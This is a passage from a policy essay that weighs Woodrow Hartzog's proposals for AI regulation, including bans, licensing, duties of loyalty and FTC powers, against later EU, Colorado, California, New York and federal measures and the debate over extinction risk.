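Hartzog's proposed rules are less clear-cut than he suggests. Someone would have to decide which constraints make facial recognition acceptable, and which secondary uses fall outside "most". A ban can also be too broad. For example, a ban on all emotion recognition would prohibit an app that describes other people's expressions to a blind user. Congress could ban emotion recognition only for employers, schools and police, but then it would be regulating uses of the technology, and Hartzog criticises people who want to regulate only uses. His own list already includes both technologies and uses, which seems sensible.

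Hartzog and colleagues accept that rules about particular technologies can become outdated. If a vendor designed its technology to avoid a ban, the general duties would still apply.

Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Hartzog how to prevent surveillance like China's monitoring of the Uyghurs and Iran's monitoring of women. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he replied that lawmakers should prohibit facial recognition and some other biometric surveillance. At the very least, he wanted to ban emotion recognition and the use of biometric surveillance in public spaces. An American ban wouldn't stop the Chinese or Iranian governments, but Hartzog later said that the United States should lead by example and should not be in a race to violate human rights. Brad Smith of Microsoft took a similar view. He said China led the world in facial recognition, and that if the United States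 had to pick a field in which not to lead, he would put this one on the list.

Bans on speech are much harder to defend. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in federal elections. Klobuchar mentioned a constitutional exception for satire. Hartzog supported the ban and suggested extending it to "abusive" practices that exploit people's "desire to believe" things. This would be riskier than Klobuchar's bill, since much ordinary campaigning appeals to what voters want to believe. Later in the hearing, he was more cautious about banning political speech.

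William Dally of NVIDIA preferred disclosure to an election ban because AI-generated content is speech and banning it would set "a dangerous precedent". That is a good objection to an election ban, but it hardly applies to Hartzog's written list, since a ban on scoring applicants' faces doesn't stop anyone from publishing an opinion. His limits on sharing data are more open to a free-speech challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Hartzog and colleagues argue that duties like loyalty fit better with free expression because people enter the relationships voluntarily.

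### Licensing and the burden of proof

Today, a company can usually release an AI system and wait for someone to prove that it does harm. Hartzog wanted to reverse this with a "justification-first" approach, under which companies would have to show a sound basis for using people's data and deploying a system before they entered the market. A new federal agency could coordinate the work. He wrote that companies should prove that their systems "will not harm us", which nobody could do if regulators took it literally. Drug regulators more realistically ask for evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

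By that standard, the facial version of the hiring software would probably fail, because the vendor has no evidence that expressions predict performance. The transcript version might get a licence for jobs where its scores predict performance, such as answering customers' questions by phone.

The 2025 essay supports licensing less firmly. It compares AI to drugs and medical devices and calls for similar tests before companies release systems to the public. But a footnote says this is "not necessarily an endorsement of an AI license system", and that the authors mean repeated testing before and after release. A few pages later, they repeat the testimony's praise for licensing almost word for word. They seem to consider licensing a good option, but not a necessary one if companies had to test their systems properly.

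Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems need a licence. Smith described an imaginary university model that does only four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4, but could help someone create a virus that spreads around the world. A rule based on size or general ability would miss such a model. Dally thought the answer should depend on how a system is used, since a mistake in choosing a medical procedure is much worse than a mistake in setting a building's temperature.

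Senator Jon Ossoff asked how anyone could control a model that helped amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, since trained models are easy to copy and move. He thought it would take international law and almost inconceivable surveillance of the internet. Even then, someone could run the model on an offline device. Dally agreed that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. He thought governments could effectively regulate how people use and deploy models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers could move abroad.

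Hartzog agreed that countries would need to cooperate, but said there were limits to what governments could know. He worried about "a level of surveillance that we've never before seen" in an attempt to track the whole AI supply chain, and said perfect control was impossible anyway. This position is consistent with his work on privacy, and it barely weakens most of his proposals. A regulator can find a retail chain that scores applicants' faces, even if the software is easy to copy, because the chain has shops, lawyers and a payroll. Someone who downloads a model to design a virus may be impossible to find. Hartzog's rules are much better suited to companies with something to lose, and he had no real answer to Ossoff's case.

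### Researchers, whistleblowers and the FTC

A researcher could test the hiring software by having actors give the same answers with different expressions, but she might worry that the vendor would sue her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hartzog asked Congress to amend that law to let researchers look for abuses while protecting the people whose data the systems hold. He also wanted whistleblowers to be free to report abuses despite non-disclosure agreements, as they are under the "Silenced No More" laws in California and Washington. An engineer at the vendor could then reveal that internal tests had found no link between smiling and good work.

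Hartzog also wanted experts in every government office that deals with AI, and more money and staff for the FTC. He asked Congress to let the FTC act against abusive practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. The chain in the example told applicants the truth about the software, so its conduct might not be deceptive. But the FTC could argue that the conduct was abusive because it took advantage of people who badly needed work.

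His most radical request was to remove the cost-benefit test from Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under this test, the FTC can't call a practice unfair if its benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the harm. Hartzog thought the test gave too little weight to human values and wellbeing. Without it, the FTC would no longer have to weigh a rejected applicant's loss against benefits such as lower prices in the chain's shops. But it could also prohibit a fraud filter that locks a few honest customers out of their accounts, even if the filter saves thousands of others from theft. Hartzog did not propose a replacement for the test.

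## Reactions, later laws and the dispute over governance strategy

Congress has not adopted Hartzog's plan, and the few published responses to it come mostly from people who already shared his views. A few days after the hearing, Zweifel-Keegan highlighted the testimony in his IAPP column, *The professor and the politicos*, and summarised it with approval. He also correctly predicted that Congress would pass no coordinated AI law that year. The Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National, later interviewed Hartzog for a podcast, *Woodrow Hartzog on the dangers of regulating AI with half measures*.

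In net.wars' *Soap dispensers and Skynet*, the columnist Wendy Grossman described a discussion of half measures at a conference of privacy law scholars. She repeated the prediction that half measures "sap the political will" for anything stronger, but added no evidence for it. She also reported remarks by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan at another event. He discussed an algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care and favoured white patients. Its supplier replied that the algorithm had accurately predicted costs, as the hospitals wanted. Narayanan thought someone should force hospitals to use a different model, and called this a political question rather than a technical one. He also said that an audit can show whom a hiring tool rejects, but nobody pays for a five-year trial of whether it picks good employees.

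AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, is an ally of Hartzog, but its agreement with him is not evidence that he influenced it. Its executive director, Amba Kak, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that Congress should limit the data companies collect, and cited an earlier article by Richards and Hartzog on loyalty. Hartzog had endorsed a call for bright-line rules that AI Now and two other groups published in August 2023.

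Opponents mostly ignored Hartzog and attacked the senators' framework. The day after the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an essay saying that the framework "Escalates the War on Computation". Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists it among his articles on the subject. Thierer later urged Congress, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, not to treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That phrase is a hostile but fair description of Hartzog's justification-first approach. Thierer also wanted to extend Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, to AI systems. Like Hartzog, Thierer distrusts procedure. He wants regulators to judge what AI systems do rather than how companies build them, but usually only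 after a system has done harm.

### Europe's bans

The European Union has gone much further than the United States with bright-line rules. Its AI Act has prohibited eight kinds of practice since 2 February 2025. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibitions overlap with most of Hartzog's list but are generally narrower.

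| Hartzog's proposed ban | What the EU AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Unconstrained facial recognition | Has no general ban, but forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV |
| Predictive policing | Bans predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits; allows forecasts about places |
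| Remote biometric identification in social spaces | Bans police from using it in real time in public, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Social scoring | Bans it where it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Fully automated hiring and firing | Has no ban, but classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight |

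An employer in the EU could not use the software that scores applicants' faces for enthusiasm, but it could use the transcript version, and the vendor could still label its output an enthusiasm score. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but it allows exceptions, including for explicit consent.

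The Act partly answers the objection that bans are too blunt. The app for blind users stays legal because lawmakers limited the ban to workplaces and schools, where bosses and teachers have power over people. The drawback of this approach is that it creates exceptions that police and companies can try to interpret broadly. The European Parliament had voted for many of these bans in June 2023, three months before Hartzog testified, so they did not originate with his testimony.

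Even regulators with the power to stop a product sometimes accept weaker measures. Kak gives the example of Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023. It lifted the block after OpenAI offered more transparency and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Both changes are half-measures in Hartzog's terms, although OpenAI might not have offered them without the block.

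### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado enacted one of the duties Hartzog recommended, then repealed it before it took effect. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required companies that built or used high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Like Connecticut's failed bill, it would have let companies use completed paperwork as evidence of care.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and lawmakers spent much of 2025 trying to amend it. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The state House then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live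 Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the original act's repeal to 14 May.

The new act covers technology that uses personal data to produce scores, recommendations and other outputs for important decisions such as hiring. EPIC notes that the act drops the duty of care and the requirement for risk management programmes. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act's supporters said people refused a job or a home deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes.

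PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new act shifts attention from the technology to its results. In Hartzog's terms, though, the act is a retreat because lawmakers removed a duty to prevent harm and kept mainly duties to explain. The old duty was already close to a checklist, so less was lost than it seems. Under the new act, the job applicant with Parkinson's disease could find out why the software had rejected her. But the act would not require the retail chain to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating against people like her, so she would have to rely on disability law.

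The weaker act has not satisfied business either. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. Failing that, he wanted companies to be able to fix violations before they face penalties. EPIC, by contrast, complained that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

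In 2026, Colorado lawmakers shelved three bills that would have limited police access to potentially identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. One dealt with location records from licence plate readers.

### Federal action and the fight over state laws

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and states have continued to regulate AI.

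Hartzog's co-author Richards (2025) told a House subcommittee that overriding state AI laws would be "a huge mistake". In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, which credits research with Hartzog, he argued that states can experiment while the technology is changing, and that regulation helps innovation because people won't adopt products they don't trust. At the same hearing, Thierer (2025) asked for a national framework so that the United States could win "the computational revolution". Mittlesteadt (2025), in testimony published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that conflicting state disclosure rules could leave consumers with less transparency.

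Richards' own examples complicate the half-measures argument. He credits state laws with making the internet safe enough for people to use their credit cards, and his examples include laws requiring privacy policies, data breach notices and consent for facial recognition. These are mostly transparency and consent rules, the approach that he and Hartzog say failed in privacy law. Both claims could be true if the rules made people comfortable online without stopping companies from exploiting their data, but in that case procedural rules achieved more than the testimony suggests.

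Some newer bills are closer to Hartzog's remedies. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Blumenthal's summary of their 2023 framework included no bright-line rule of this kind. A 2025 North Carolina bill, SB 624, proposed licences for chatbots that handle health information and a duty of loyalty to chatbot users. The duty resembles the one that Hartzog and Richards have proposed, though the bill's sponsors may not have taken the idea from them.

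The software industry opposes much of this. Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, told Illinois senators on behalf of BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, that product liability is a poor fit for AI. She said that a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, and that the harm may depend on how a customer used the system. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability, but it is weaker where courts ask whether a safer design was available, since a careful developer would have asked the same question.

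Pensyl supported risk management programmes and impact assessments. She was also open to a duty of care, especially one paired with a list of actions that would satisfy it, as in Colorado's original law. But she opposed mandatory outside audits because no professional body certifies AI auditors and because audits can expose trade secrets and personal data. So industry doesn't welcome every half-measure, and an independent audit must be a greater threat to companies than Hartzog's phrase "box-checking" implies.

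In September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's term for all AI. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are supposed to hire the auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The accord is a half-measure by Hartzog's definition, because it relies on voluntary promises and audits and leaves the companies' business models alone.

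The government has also stopped companies from selling models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

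This is a substantive power, but a poor version of the licensing that Hartzog proposed. According to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Both the framework and a licensing system need transparency, because without published criteria, companies don't know what they must prove and the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

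### Disclosure first or limits first?

Before California passed a weaker AI law, it considered a stronger one, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required a yearly outside audit.

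Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". Hartzog had used the same phrase a year earlier to argue for stronger rules. Newsom's use of it shows a weakness in Hartzog's argument, since almost any law leaves some risks unaddressed and an opponent can call it falsely reassuring.

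Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It used the example of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the dangers of their products, to argue that disclosure can give lawmakers evidence they would otherwise lack. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice and became law in September 2025.

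California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect certain employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own plan. The law does not impose a general duty of care, require outside audits, or let the state block a dangerous model.

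Supporters of starting with disclosure can point out that SB 1047 isn't law and so protects nobody. SB 53 at least makes companies' safety promises enforceable, which addresses one of Hartzog's complaints about ethical principles. Its incident reports could also show lawmakers where stricter limits are needed. A procedural rule can also become almost a ban if people can enforce it. Kak cites an Illinois law that requires consent before companies collect biometric data and, unusually, lets individuals sue. A lawsuit under that law led to a settlement that permanently barred Clearview AI from offering its face database to most private companies. Hartzog lists consent as a half-measure, but in this case it had much of the effect of a prohibition.

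Those who want limits first reply that companies write their own plans under SB 53, so a cautious lawyer can make them easy to follow. The law's main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Hartzog argues in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* that companies will take everything they can to develop AI and that people will get used to it. If lawmakers wait for evidence, a harmful practice may already seem normal and employ thousands of people by the time they have it.

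California's strong bill came first and failed because the governor rejected it. SB 53, the later disclosure law, can't have caused that defeat, so California's experience does not show that weak rules use up political will. New York provides better evidence for Hartzog. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments modelled largely on SB 53, which had become the upper limit for New York's law. Hochul might have vetoed the stronger bill anyway, but SB 53 gave her an easy alternative. AI Law Tracker lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

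Limits also have practical problems. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible, and warn that lawyers may propose rules that nobody can implement. An agency can't sensibly refuse a licence without good tests and staff who understand the results. Lawmakers could pass disclosure rules now and include a limit that takes effect once an agency is ready. This compromise is risky, because in Colorado the delay gave opponents two years to remove the duty of care.

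### The argument over extinction

SB 1047 and SB 53 both focus on catastrophes, which are not Hartzog's priority. He and his colleagues distinguish two "existential" questions. The "micro" question is whether a particular system, such as face surveillance, should exist at all. The "macro" question, which they call a "red herring", is whether superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. They object to the claim that this threat is so great that it deserves priority over harms already happening. They also quote Hartzog's view that if AI does cause existential harm, "industry will be the engine", rather than runaway automation.

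Richards made a similar complaint at the scholars' conference. According to net.wars, he said people talk about AI either as an existential risk or as "a soap dispenser that doesn't work on brown hands". He thought the real problem was the social change in between.

People who worry about catastrophic AI can accept that companies would be responsible. A company might build a system for profit and then lose control of it, and the automation would then be both driven by industry and runaway. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned the same Senate subcommittee about loss of control in July 2023. The essay mainly argues about what deserves attention, and it doesn't show that losing control is impossible or even very unlikely.

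Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so attention to existential risk could still displace work on present harms in Congress. For example, SB 1047 took up a great deal of attention in California and would have done nothing about hiring software.

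The essay also treats fear of extinction as a branch of the "inevitability narrative", the idea that nobody can stop AI, which poorly describes people who want to stop it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It applies Hartzog's micro question to systems he considers a distraction. Reason objects in its headline that a broad definition could cover products people already use. Hartzog's proposed ban on emotion recognition could also cover too much if defined broadly.

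The two camps could support many of the same tools, including licensing, testing before release, liability for foreseeable harm, and whistleblower protections. They would still need to agree on which systems these rules cover. A duty of loyalty would do little to contain a model that had escaped its developer's control, and a rule that applies only to the largest models would not cover software that scores job applicants' faces. SB 53's whistleblower protections, for example, cover certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but not an engineer at a small hiring-software vendor who finds that smiling does not predict job performance.
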